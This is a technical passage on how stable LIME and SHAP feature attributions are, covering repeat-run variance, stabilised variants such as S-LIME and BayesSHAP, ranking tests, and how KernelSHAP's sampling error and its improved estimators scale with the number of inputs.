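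A simpler measure for a single attribution is the *relative standard deviation*, which is the attribution's standard deviation over the runs divided by the absolute value of its mean. An attribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a relative standard deviation of 50%. The measure becomes very large for attributions close to zero, and an explanation of 7,440 inputs may contain thousands of those, so it is best used only for the features that a report names.

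For input sensitivity, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the *local Lipschitz estimate*:

L̂(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the maximum covers all inputs x′ within a small distance of x. A value of 5 means that, for the worst neighbour, the attributions moved five times as far as the input did. Because each step of the search for the worst neighbour needs a new explanation, they limited the search to 40 steps per input for LIME and SHAP, so their values are lower limits on the true maximum. When they added slight noise to images of handwritten digits, the classifier's predicted probability barely changed, but some explanations, including LIME's, changed dramatically.

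Repeat-run instability can inflate this estimate of input sensitivity. Suppose two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.05 through sampling alone. If the neighbour lies 0.01 away, dividing that difference by the distance gives a ratio of about 5, even when the underlying attributions are identical. A tester can avoid this by averaging many runs at each point or by using the same coalitions for both.

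Fouladgar, Alirezaie and Främling (2022), in *Metrics and Evaluations of Time Series Explanations*, designed measures for flattened time series. They add noise to only the earlier or only the later half of a window, keep the altered series whose predicted class stays the same, and measure how much the attributions change. They also include real training examples close to the window. On a model that recognises emotional states from eight signals recorded by a chest-worn device, LIME's sensitivity fell by about 0.1 when the window grew from 30 to 60 time steps.

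That result is weak evidence that longer series make LIME more stable. The measures do not adjust for the size of the attributions, so a method or window with smaller attributions looks less sensitive. Fouladgar and colleagues suspect that this affected their comparison between methods. To save time, they also gave LIME only 50 samples for the 240 inputs of the shorter window, so much of the change in its attributions was probably sampling noise.

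### LIME on 30 and on 600 inputs

The best-known measurements of how stable LIME's explanations are across repeated runs come from Zhou and colleagues. They first tested a random forest of 500 trees that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 features. They explained the prediction for one tumour 100 times, using 1,000 samples and selecting five features each time. Only three features appeared in every explanation. They then tested the sepsis network, which has 600 inputs, with 1,000 samples per run. The table gives the average Jaccard index over 20 runs.

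| Features compared | Tumour, 30 inputs | Sepsis patient 1, 600 inputs | Sepsis patient 2, 600 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The tumour explanations are less stable than their scores suggest. All 20 runs chose the same two leading features, but not always in the same order. A score of 0.61 corresponds to 15 runs putting one of them first and five putting the other first. The runs agreed much less often on the fourth feature. They all shared the same top three, so any two runs score at least 3/5 = 0.6 on the top four even if their fourth features differ. An average of 0.66 therefore means that only about 15% of pairs agreed on the fourth feature.

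For the sepsis patients, two runs usually disagreed even about which cell was most important. The pattern also held over 50 cases per task, where the averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 for tumours and from 0.34 to 0.54 for sepsis.

These results do not show how much of the difference comes from the number of inputs, because the two tasks also use different models and data. Zhou and colleagues' appendix shows how much the model matters. They trained a support-vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, on the same 30 tumour features. LIME always chose the same top feature for it, but the index fell to 0.35 for the top two and 0.18 for the top five, as low as for the sepsis patients. The tasks also differ in sampling, since 1,000 samples provide 33 per input in the tumour task and fewer than two in the sepsis task. Isolating the effect of dimension would require models that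 differ only in how many inputs they take.

### How S-LIME chooses its sample size

LIME's feature selection can be unstable even when the model is linear. Zhou and colleagues show this with the function x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, using independent inputs and no noise. With 1,000 samples, Lasso picked x₃ before x₂ in roughly 20% of runs. Ordinary least squares would have recovered all three coefficients exactly from the same samples. The selection step is unstable because it compares correlations in a random sample, and those of x₂ and x₃ are nearly equal.

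S-LIME, their stabilised version, adds a statistical test to this step. Lasso builds up its list one feature at a time, each time adding the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the current fit leaves unexplained. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the correlations of the two leading candidates in a sample of size n. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α · √(2s²/n)

where s² measures how much the difference between the candidates varies from sample to sample. Z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 1.645 for α = 0.05. The factor of 2 allows for the fact that a repeat run would have sampling noise of its own.

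If the lead is too small, S-LIME increases the sample to

n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

and starts again. Here p is the estimated probability that a repeat run would reverse the order of the two candidates. Suppose n = 1,000, p = 0.2 and α = 0.05. Then Z_p = 0.842 and n′ = 1,000 · (1.645 / 0.842)², or about 3,820 samples. A closer contest is far more expensive. With p = 0.4, the rule asks for about 42,000.

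If two features matter equally, no sample is large enough to separate them, so S-LIME needs a cap on the number of samples. Zhou and colleagues set the cap at 10,000 for the random forest and 100,000 for the support-vector machine and the sepsis network. For the tumour in the table, the index rose to 1.0 for the top one to four features and 0.85 for the top five. It rose to between 0.89 and 1.0 for the first sepsis patient and between 0.78 and 1.0 for the second.

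This is a large improvement, but S-LIME could use up to 100 times as many samples as the LIME runs in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues do not report results for LIME with the same number of samples, so it is unclear how much the test adds beyond the effect of a larger sample. S-LIME has the practical advantage of drawing extra samples only for cases that need them. At one millisecond per model call, an explanation that reaches the higher cap takes 100 seconds.

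When the rule requires more samples than the cap allows, S-LIME makes one last pass at the cap and returns its list without testing it. A user has to check whether this happened before treating the list as stable. Even a list that passed has a limited guarantee, because the test compares only the two leading candidates at each step. With 600 inputs, dozens of others may score nearly as high, and any of them could be selected in another run. The error rate also applies to each step separately, so the risk of at least one error across five selections at α = 0.05 could reach 25%. The test does not check whether a linear model suits the network, and Zhou and colleagues doubt that a few linear terms can describe a recurrent network on time-series data.

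### LIME and SHAP on business processes

*Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to a controlled comparison of input length. It studies models that use a log of the steps so far to predict how a business process will end, such as whether an applicant will accept a loan. One encoding summarises the log in counts and averages, so the number of inputs hardly depends on how long the process has run. Another gives each step its own inputs, so the number keeps growing, in one case to 1,654.

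They trained a separate model for each length of history, explained each case ten times, and compared the ten most important features across those explanations. Their measure of agreement, unlike the Jaccard index, corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical selections and averages 0 for random ones. On the loan log, LIME scored 0.57 with summaries and 0.24 with step-by-step inputs. On a log of hospital sepsis cases, the scores were 0.50 and 0.33. LIME also took longer as the list of inputs grew.

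Length seems to affect stability, but so do the model and the data. When one model handled all histories in the hospital log, LIME scored only 0.20 even with summaries. LIME was more stable on a manufacturing log than on the hospital log, even though the manufacturing histories were longer. Velmurugan and colleagues link this to sparse data and an overfitted model, which got 92.5% of training cases right but only 61.8% of test cases.

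SHAP scored 1.00 in every setting. The study does not name the SHAP algorithm, but it was probably TreeSHAP, because all the models were boosted decision trees built with XGBoost and SHAP generally needed less than a second per explanation. TreeSHAP does not sample coalitions, so it scores 1.00 by construction, and the result is not evidence of how stable KernelSHAP would be on a neural network.

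Even perfectly stable explanations were not very accurate. Velmurugan and colleagues changed the features that each explanation rated most important and measured the effect on the prediction. SHAP did better than LIME, mostly by small margins, and both scored low to moderate. They also found no relation between stability and this measure of accuracy. This may be partly because they used the features that appeared most often over ten runs, which smooths out LIME's variation but takes ten times as much computation.

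They also measured the stability of the attributions themselves, by dividing each attribution's variance by its mean and subtracting the average ratio from 1. This ratio depends on the units, so scores are comparable only between explanations on the same scale. For example, an attribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a ratio of 0.025, but if the same model reports percentages instead of probabilities, the ratio becomes 2.5.

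### Attributions with error bars

Slack and colleagues introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which attach a *credible interval* to each attribution. If the methods' assumptions hold, a 95% interval should have a 95% probability of containing the value that a very large sample would give. The main assumption is that the gap between the model's output and the linear fit behaves like random noise. The intervals are wide when the fit is poor or there are few samples.

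The same reasoning predicts how many more samples a user needs. After a first batch of S samples, the number still to draw is

G = 4s² / [ π̄ · (W / z)² ] − S

where s² is the weighted average squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average sample weight, W is the desired margin on either side of the attribution, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With S = 200, s² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, a margin of ±0.02 takes about 570 more samples. Halving the margin to ±0.01 takes about 2,870. On images of the digit 4, the estimated need varied between images from 200 to 20,000 samples at the stricter levels of certainty, so a single default budget will be wasteful for some inputs and too small for others.

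Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the value computed from 10,000. A 95% interval should contain that value about 95% of the time. Depending on the data, the BayesLIME intervals did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, and the BayesSHAP intervals 87.9% to 98.4%. These are good results for only 100 samples, but the images had only 20 superpixels each.

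The method could fail badly with thousands of players. A linear model with 7,440 coefficients can fit the first 200 samples almost perfectly. The error s² is then close to zero, and the formula gives an estimate of hardly any additional samples. The first batch has to be much larger than the number of players for s² to be meaningful.

The intervals can also be too wide. In the earlier example with three inputs, KernelSHAP returns the exact Shapley values even though the linear fit misses four of the outputs. BayesSHAP would treat those misses as noise and report uncertainty even though no sampling error remains. Its intervals combine sampling error with the linear model's misfit, and a user cannot tell from the width alone which is larger.

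Slack and colleagues report that their Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP are on average 53% more stable than the originals. They measured input sensitivity with the local Lipschitz estimate, so the figure does not show how far repeated runs agree. The gain must come from how the Bayesian versions choose samples in this test, not from the intervals they add, because with the same samples their central estimates are identical to LIME's or KernelSHAP's. They favour coalitions whose outputs the current fit predicts with least confidence. On one set of dog images, this *focused sampling* settled within a couple of hundred model calls, while random sampling needed more than 1,000.

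### Tests for stable rankings

Many users care less about the exact attributions than about which features rank highest. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops tests for whether the top K features are the ones that unlimited sampling would give, either in the same order or as a set regardless of order.

In the simplest case, where the runner-up is the feature most likely to outrank the leader, the test divides the gap between their attributions by the gap's standard error. Suppose the leader has an attribution of 0.12 and the runner-up 0.10, each with a standard error of 0.01. The gap of 0.02 is 1.41 times its standard error, less than the 1.645 required at α = 0.1, so the test does not confirm the leader's rank. About 35% more samples would be enough if the gap stayed the same.

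Goldwasser and Hooker applied the tests to neural networks with 12 to 30 features, using KernelSHAP's default number of samples. They explained 30 cases per dataset 50 times each and counted how often the tests confirmed a wrong ranking. The error rate never exceeded the chosen limit, but the tests often confirmed very little. On a credit dataset with 20 features, the test at α = 0.05 could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases. For the hospital record, the default number of samples provides far fewer coalitions per feature, so a confirmed top ten seems unlikely.

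The obvious remedy is to keep sampling until the test succeeds, but repeated testing gives chance more opportunities to produce a false success. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways around this:

- SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP with a stricter test that remains valid however often the user looks at the results.
- StableSHAP estimates each feature's attribution from separate samples. When it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws a new, larger batch for those two only.

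With a limit of 50,000 samples, SPRT-SHAP confirmed the order of the top five features often enough to be evaluated in only one of ten combinations of dataset and error rate. It did better at confirming which features were in the top five. StableSHAP produced usable results for both tasks in all ten combinations. The published error rates exclude cases in which a method failed to reach a verdict in more than 10% of its runs, so they describe the easier cases.

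StableSHAP would also need a lot of computation for long records. It starts with 100 samples for every feature, and each sample compares the model's output with and without that feature. The hospital record would need about 1.5 million coalition evaluations before the first test. SPRT-SHAP avoids this because KernelSHAP estimates all attributions from the same coalitions, but this makes the estimates correlated, while the theory assumes they are independent. The tests still kept their error rates with up to 30 features, but it is unknown whether they would with thousands.

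A confirmed ranking is the strongest available evidence that more sampling would not change the order of the leading features, but only for the same model, input and background. The variance estimates behind the ranking can also determine when KernelSHAP stops sampling.

### Checks on nearby inputs and retrained models

None of these sampling tests can detect the other kinds of instability. For input sensitivity, Vascotto and colleagues propose a score between 0 and 1 that averages how well an explanation agrees with those of similar inputs, or neighbours. The fixed range makes the score easier to compare across models and datasets than the local Lipschitz estimate, which has no upper limit. However, an average can be high even if the explanation for one neighbour is very different, and the score depends on how the tester generates the neighbours. Vascotto and colleagues argue for realistic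 neighbours and expect them to give higher scores than random changes, which may produce inputs unlike anything in the data. They tested the score on eight tabular datasets with three explanation methods for neural networks. They left out LIME and SHAP because they considered both already known to be unstable, so how useful the score is for these two is untested.

Changes in an explanation after the model is retrained are harder to remove, because both explanations may be correct. A patient's temperature at hour 23 is usually close to the temperature at hour 24. One network may rely mainly on the first reading, and another, trained on the same data with a different seed, may rely mainly on the second. The two networks can predict almost equally well, but accurate explanations of them will rank the two hours in opposite orders.

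*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers features so strongly correlated that training can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. It proves that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. A faithful and complete ranking has to follow each model, so it reverses when the models' order does. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. Flattened time series should be especially prone to it, because neighbouring hours of the same variable are often almost interchangeable.

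Given the theorem, an analyst can either explain the one model in use and accept that the order of correlated features may reverse up to half the time after retraining, or combine attributions from an ensemble of models and report a tie between features that the data cannot separate. The tie reflects the data more accurately, but it describes the ensemble, so it may not match the model that made the prediction. Using an ensemble also multiplies the computing time. With 20 retrained networks, one explanation of the hospital record at KernelSHAP's default budget and 100 background rows would take more than nine hours.

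## Sampling error in Shapley values as the number of inputs grows

People often attribute KernelSHAP's run-to-run differences on large inputs to the number of coalitions. An input with d players has 2ᵈ coalitions, so for large d a computer can evaluate only a tiny fraction of them. For the hospital record with 7,440 inputs, the default budget is 16,928 coalitions, out of a total that has 2,240 digits. They conclude that the estimates must be poor.

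The error of a sampled average depends on how much the sampled values vary and how many of them there are. The share of all possible values in the sample hardly matters, which is why a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a city of one million. More inputs still make Shapley values harder to estimate, because each attribution becomes smaller and the same error is larger relative to it.

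### Why the fraction of coalitions hardly matters

If one of the changes averaged in a Shapley value has a spread (standard deviation) of s, the average of P independent samples has a standard error, or typical distance from the true value, of

standard error = s / √P

The formula for the standard error does not include 2ᵈ, the total number of coalitions, which would matter only if the sample covered much of that total. Drawing half of all coalitions without repeats gives a standard error 29% lower than drawing the same number with repeats. With 30 players and 5,000 sampled coalitions, the difference is about 0.0002%.

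Linear models are the clearest counterexample to the argument. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that KernelSHAP returns their exact Shapley values once the sampled coalitions provide d − 1 independent equations. If the hospital's model were linear, 7,439 suitable coalitions would eliminate the sampling error.

Experiments on nonlinear models gave similar results. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, tested a variant of KernelSHAP with ten coalitions per input, so the sample grew in proportion to the number of inputs, d, far more slowly than the 2ᵈ possible coalitions. They measured error as the squared length of the error vector divided by the squared length of the true attribution vector. The average error barely changed between census data with 12 inputs (0.0042) and health-survey data with 79 (0.0051), although the share of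 coalitions sampled fell from 3% to about one in 10²¹. It was 0.0026 on synthetic data with 60 inputs and 0.0139 on crime data with 101.

### Smaller attributions need more precise estimates

Additivity fixes the sum of the attributions, so their average shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If the prediction exceeds the background prediction by 1, the average attribution is 0.1 with 10 inputs and 0.001 with 1,000. A standard error of 0.01 is therefore a tenth of the average attribution with 10 inputs and ten times the average with 1,000.

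*Permutation sampling*, the simplest estimator, averages each player's changes over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. Each order gives one sample for every player and takes about d model calls with a single background row. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

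Suppose the attributions sum to 1 and the user wants a standard error of 10% of the average attribution, or 0.1/d. Setting s/√P equal to 0.1/d gives

P = 100 · s² · d²

With a spread of s = 0.05 and 10 inputs, 25 orders are enough, which takes about 250 model calls. With 1,000 inputs and the same spread, the user needs 250,000 orders, or about 250 million calls. The number of calls grows with the cube of the number of inputs, d, which is far slower than 2ᵈ.

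The spread probably shrinks as d grows, because a model with more inputs usually depends less on each one. The table starts from a spread of 0.05 at 10 inputs and lists the number of model calls needed under three assumptions.

| Spread of one change | 10 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 7,440 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.05 | 250 | 250 million | 103 billion |
| Falls as 1/√d | 250 | 2.5 million | 138 million |
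| Falls as 1/d | 250 | 25,000 | 186,000 |

At one millisecond per call, the last column ranges from more than three years to three minutes. The top row is unrealistic for many models because a constant spread of 0.05 requires an output that repeatedly rises and falls as inputs are added. If the output only rises, the d changes in any order are positive and sum to 1, so their squares sum to at most 1. The typical spread is then at most 1/√d, or 0.032 for 1,000 inputs. The bottom row describes a model in which each input has a small effect that hardly depends on the others. A pilot run of a few dozen orders would show roughly which row applies.

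A target of 10% of the average attribution is also stricter than many users need. A doctor may care only about a few cells with attributions around 0.05. With s = 0.05, a standard error of 0.005 takes 100 orders regardless of the number of inputs, which means 744,000 calls for the hospital record. But 100 orders are enough only if a few cells stand out from the rest.

### Three sources of variance

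Permutation sampling uses each model output for at most two players: the one that has just arrived and the one that arrives next. Other estimators use each output for every player, but this can increase the variance. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, trace the differences in accuracy to the quantity on which each estimator's variance depends:

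- For permutation sampling, it is the change in output when a player joins.
- For *maximum sample reuse* (MSR), which takes a weighted average of all sampled outputs for each player, it is the output itself.
- For KernelSHAP, it is the gap between the output and the fitted linear function.

Suppose a model's outputs are all near 0.7, one input typically changes them by 0.01, and a linear function predicts them to within 0.005. MSR and KernelSHAP both use every output to estimate every input's Shapley value. MSR's estimates are still noisy because it estimates differences of about 0.01 from numbers around 0.7, while KernelSHAP's noise comes only from the linear function's errors of up to 0.005.

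*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) showed the advantage of regression over averaging changes on a dense decision tree with 10 features and on a tree that used only 3 of 100. This advantage does not hold on every dataset. Witter and colleagues found that, with 40 coalitions per input, KernelSHAP had a lower average error than permutation sampling overall, but about twice its error on breast-cancer data.

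### Error bars and a stopping rule for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP originally had no way to measure the accuracy of its estimates, so Covert and Lee (2021) set out to develop one in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The regression combines two averages over the sampled coalitions: how often each pair of inputs appears together, and how high the output is when each input is present. The first does not depend on the model, so Covert and Lee calculated it exactly and sampled only the second. The resulting estimator, *unbiased KernelSHAP*, is correct on average, and by standard theory its variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled.

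Unbiased KernelSHAP is also much less accurate than the original. Across four datasets, it needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples to reach the same error. The original is more accurate because some of its errors cancel. If a sample happens to include too many high-output coalitions containing temperature, both averages shift and the regression corrects for it. Unbiased KernelSHAP replaces one average with its exact value, which removes that correction. Witter and colleagues build on the equivalent MSR estimator, whose variance depends on the whole output for the same reason.

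Covert and Lee therefore recommend the original KernelSHAP estimator. It may be biased, but in their tests the bias was negligible. They could not prove how quickly its variance falls, but found that it was inversely proportional to the number of samples. *Shapley Values* later proved that the estimates are normally distributed around the true values when the sample is large.

Error bars for these estimates take little extra computation. A user can divide the sampled coalitions into batches, solve the regression for each batch, and scale the standard deviation across batches to the full sample size. Suppose 20 batches of 1,000 coalitions give attributions for lactate with a standard deviation of 0.02. The estimate from all 20,000 then has a standard error of about 0.02 · √(1,000/20,000) = 0.0045, and a 95% interval of about ±0.009. But each batch must be large enough to determine every coefficient,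 so the hospital record would need batches of well over 7,440 coalitions.

Covert and Lee stop sampling when

largest standard error < t · (largest attribution − smallest attribution)

with t = 0.01, for example. If the attributions range from −0.08 to 0.12, sampling stops when every standard error is below 0.002. The same law predicts how long this will take. If the largest standard error is 0.008 after 5,000 coalitions, it has to fall by a factor of four, which takes 16 times as many coalitions, or 80,000. In tests on census data, these forecasts were somewhat too high at first but became more accurate as sampling continued.

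The rule suits a chart of the largest attributions better than a full ranking. If 7,440 attributions sum to 1, their average is 0.00013, so a standard error of 0.002 is 15 times the average. KernelSHAP could satisfy the rule while most of the ranking was still noise.

### Why it helps to sample coalitions in pairs

Covert and Lee also proposed *paired sampling*, in which KernelSHAP evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of players the coalition leaves out. Without pairing, the original estimator needed on average nine times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. Musco and Witter found that pairing cut the squared error of their own estimator by a factor of about four or more at every budget they tested.

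The model 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₃ from the first section illustrates this. Its Shapley values are 7, 2 and 3. If KernelSHAP samples only the coalitions {x₁} and {x₁, x₃}, whose outputs are 4 and 10, the required total of 12 leads to attributions of 4, 2 and 6, which are too low for x₁ and too high for x₃. If it instead samples {x₁} and its complement {x₂, x₃}, the outputs are 4 and 2. Fitting the first output alone would give φ₁ = 4. Fitting the second alone would give φ₂ + φ₃ = 2, and therefore φ₁ = 10, because the total is 12. The regression fits both and returns the midpoint, 7, which is the correct value for x₁.

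The errors cancel because Shapley values depend on only part of the function v. Any v splits into an *odd* part, which changes sign when the coalition is replaced by its complement, and an *even* part, which stays the same:

v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(complement of S) ] / 2

v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(complement of S) ] / 2

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the even part has no effect on the Shapley values. One way to see this is to add the players in some order and then in the reverse order. If player i joins coalition S the first time, it joins the complement of S ∪ {i} the second time. An even function has the same value on a coalition and its complement, so the change i makes the second time is the negative of the change it made the first time, and the two cancel in the average over all orders.

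Unpaired KernelSHAP fits a linear function to the odd and even parts together, and the error in fitting the even part adds noise to the estimate. Pairing splits the regression into a separate problem for each part, so the even part no longer affects the estimate.

When a model has only individual effects and joint effects of two inputs, its odd part is exactly linear, and *Shapley Values* shows that paired KernelSHAP makes no error. The hospital record has 27.7 million pairs of inputs, but 7,439 independent pairs of coalitions would be enough to eliminate the error for such a model. The default budget of 16,928 coalitions provides 8,464 pairs, but the user would have to turn off the package's default selection of ten features.

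Pairing each coalition with its complement does not always reduce the error. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, show that for unbiased estimators, pairing helps if the product of the two outputs is positive on average. This always holds for probabilities, but it can fail for log-odds, which may be positive or negative. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that 10,000 coalitions sampled in pairs give only 5,000 independent draws, half as many as unpaired sampling, but paired sampling was still more accurate on every dataset they tested.

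Many users already have this improvement, because the SHAP package's KernelSHAP includes paired sampling. It also avoids repeating coalitions of a given size when the budget is large enough to cover all of them. Further gains have to come from choosing better coalitions or fitting a better function.

### Leverage SHAP changes which coalitions are sampled

KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, so it picks many that are almost empty or almost full. With 1,000 inputs, 13% of its draws keep or remove a single input, and only 15% keep between 250 and 750. The regression must use Lundberg and Lee's weights to return Shapley values, but the sampling probabilities can differ from those weights because the regression can correct for any mismatch.

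Musco and Witter chose the probabilities from *leverage scores*, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence its solution. Calculating these scores normally requires every row, and this regression has almost 2ᵈ rows. But they proved that a coalition's score is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, which makes sampling easy. The sampler picks a size between 1 and d − 1 with equal probability, then picks a random coalition of that size. With 1,000 inputs, half of the draws keep between 250 and 750 inputs. The Shapley formula also gives every coalition size the same total weight.

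With ten coalitions per input, this method, *Leverage SHAP*, had on average about half the error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP. On the crime data, the relative squared error fell from 0.023 to 0.014, which still left an error vector about 12% as long as the vector of true attributions. The default budget for the hospital record provides only 2.3 coalitions per input.

The advantage of sampling by leverage scores may depend on the model. In *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025), Chen, Seshadri and colleagues found that leverage scores worked somewhat better than KernelSHAP's probabilities on most data, but also proved that KernelSHAP's probabilities can need far fewer samples for some models.

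### Fitting more than a linear function

KernelSHAP's remaining error comes from what a linear function cannot fit, so a more flexible function should reduce it. That function's own Shapley values must be easy to compute.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add joint terms to the regression and then divide each fitted term equally among its inputs. Unlike an ordinary approximation, this gives the exact Shapley values once the sample includes all coalitions, whichever joint terms the user adds. They also prove that paired KernelSHAP gives the same answer as PolySHAP with a term for every pair of inputs, so users of paired sampling need terms for groups of three inputs to see any benefit. There are 166,650 of these terms for 101 inputs and 69 billion for the hospital record, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms.

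*RegressionMSR*, the method of Witter and colleagues, can use decision trees instead. It relies on the linearity of Shapley values: for any function g,

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

The method fits boosted trees g to the sampled outputs and computes their Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the second term by applying MSR to the gaps between v and g. If the trees fit well, the gaps are small and so is the noise. To keep the estimate unbiased, the method divides the coalitions into ten parts, fits the trees on nine and measures the gaps on the tenth, then repeats this for each part. With 40 coalitions per input, its average error was 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With very few coalitions, there is too little data to fit the trees well, and KernelSHAP is more accurate.

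*OddSHAP*, which Fumagalli and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines these ideas in three steps:

1. It evaluates coalitions in pairs and keeps half the difference between the two outputs, which is the odd part.
2. It fits boosted trees to the sampled outputs to find the joint effects that matter most.
3. It fits a regression with one term per input plus the selected joint terms, all of them odd functions, and computes the Shapley values from the result.

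The terms have the form (−1)ᵏ, where k is the number of inputs in both the coalition and a chosen group. A term is odd exactly when its group has an odd number of members. OddSHAP can therefore skip all groups of two or four and use its budget on groups of three or five.

By default, OddSHAP uses one regression term for every ten coalitions. For the hospital record, it would need at least 74,400 coalitions to fit even the individual terms. With fewer, it returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees without any correction. With 100 coalitions per input, the regression table would take about 220 GB. The regression time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend limiting the number of joint terms when using many coalitions.

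### A benchmark with up to 101 inputs

Fumagalli and colleagues compared these estimators on 30 predictions from each of eight models, with about 100 coalitions per input. The table gives the mean squared error for five of the models.

| Estimator | Text, 14 inputs | Image, 16 inputs | Cancer, 30 inputs | Health survey, 79 inputs | Crime, 101 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00062 | 0.00012 | 0.00011 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
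| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000035 | 0.000032 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.000010 | 0.00030 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000013 | 0.0000042 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable. The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so multiplying all outputs by 100 would multiply the errors by 10,000 without making any explanation worse. The larger errors in the crime column therefore don't show that a model with 101 inputs is thousands of times harder to explain than one with 30.

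In the crime column, permutation sampling's error is 21 times OddSHAP's, and Leverage SHAP's is almost six times OddSHAP's. Since error is inversely proportional to the budget, permutation sampling would need roughly 230,000 coalitions to match OddSHAP's error with 11,126.

The gains may be smaller for neural networks, the models that most need sampling. Measuring the error requires exact Shapley values, so all the table's models with 30 or more inputs are boosted trees, for which TreeSHAP can compute them. Witter and colleagues likewise used random forests for their larger datasets. OddSHAP and RegressionMSR also use boosted trees to approximate the model being explained. On the two neural networks in the table, OddSHAP was only 1.7 and 2.7 times more accurate than Leverage SHAP, and RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate than OddSHAP.

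Results for another method in the benchmark support this concern. The method assumes that there are no joint effects of five or more inputs, and it did very well on most of the tree models but poorly on both neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that such effects are negligible in the trees and substantial in the networks. No one has measured how well any of these estimators works on a recurrent network with 600 inputs.

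### How many samples are provably enough

Several theorems guarantee a given accuracy if the number of coalitions grows roughly in proportion to d. In the table, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and the first three rows omit constant factors.

| Estimator | Sufficient number of coalitions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage SHAP | d · log(d/δ) + d/(εδ) | squared error at most ε · γ times the squared length of the true attribution vector |
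| KernelSHAP | d · log d · [ R/(δε²) + log(d/δ) ] | length of the error vector below ε |
| RegressionMSR | d/(εδ) | squared error at most ε times the weighted squared misfit of g |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP with improved sampling | (4 · d · D · C²/ε²) · ln(2/δ) | length of the error vector below ε |

The first three depend on how well a simpler function fits v. For Leverage SHAP, γ compares what the best linear function misses with what it explains, and is zero for a linear model. Musco and Witter found that errors grow with γ in practice. For KernelSHAP, R is a similar measure of misfit. Chen and colleagues, who proved the first guarantee of this kind for KernelSHAP, acknowledge that users cannot calculate such quantities, because this requires the outputs for all coalitions. A hospital therefore cannot use the theorems to choose a budget, although they do explain why the methods work.

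The last bound, from Li and colleagues, requires only that no output exceeds C in absolute value. For Shapley values, the factor D is always below π², or about 9.9, so the bound can be calculated. For the hospital record, with probabilities as outputs (C = 1), an error length of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure, the bound is about 106 million coalitions. That number is enough for even the worst possible model, so a real model should need far fewer.

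The bound applies to the error of the whole vector, so individual attributions can still have large errors relative to their size. If an error of length 0.1 is spread evenly over 7,440 attributions, each is off by 0.0012, almost nine times the average attribution when the attributions sum to 1. Reducing this to 10% of the average would take 7,440 times as many coalitions. The number of coalitions needed then grows in proportion to d² instead of d, as in the middle row of the permutation example.

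*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simple law, variance divided by budget, describes most current estimators well once the budget reaches about d times a power of log d. This is far below 2ᵈ, but for the hospital record d · log d is already about 66,000, four times the default budget. At the default, even error bars based on this law may be unreliable.

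### Accurate attributions can still have an unstable order

A small average error does not guarantee a stable ranking. Suppose two inputs have true attributions of 0.0102 and 0.0100, and KernelSHAP estimates each with an independent standard error of 0.001. Both estimates are accurate to about 10%, but their difference has a standard error of 0.0014, seven times the true gap, so they come out in the wrong order in 44% of runs. Getting the order right in 95% of runs would take about 135 times as many coalitions.

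Near-ties between attributions become more common as inputs are added, because more attributions share the same total. If d attributions are evenly spaced between 0 and 2/d, the gap between neighbours is about 2/d², which is 0.02 for 10 inputs and 0.000002 for 1,000. Few users need the complete order, but even a top-ten list depends on the gap between the tenth and eleventh inputs.

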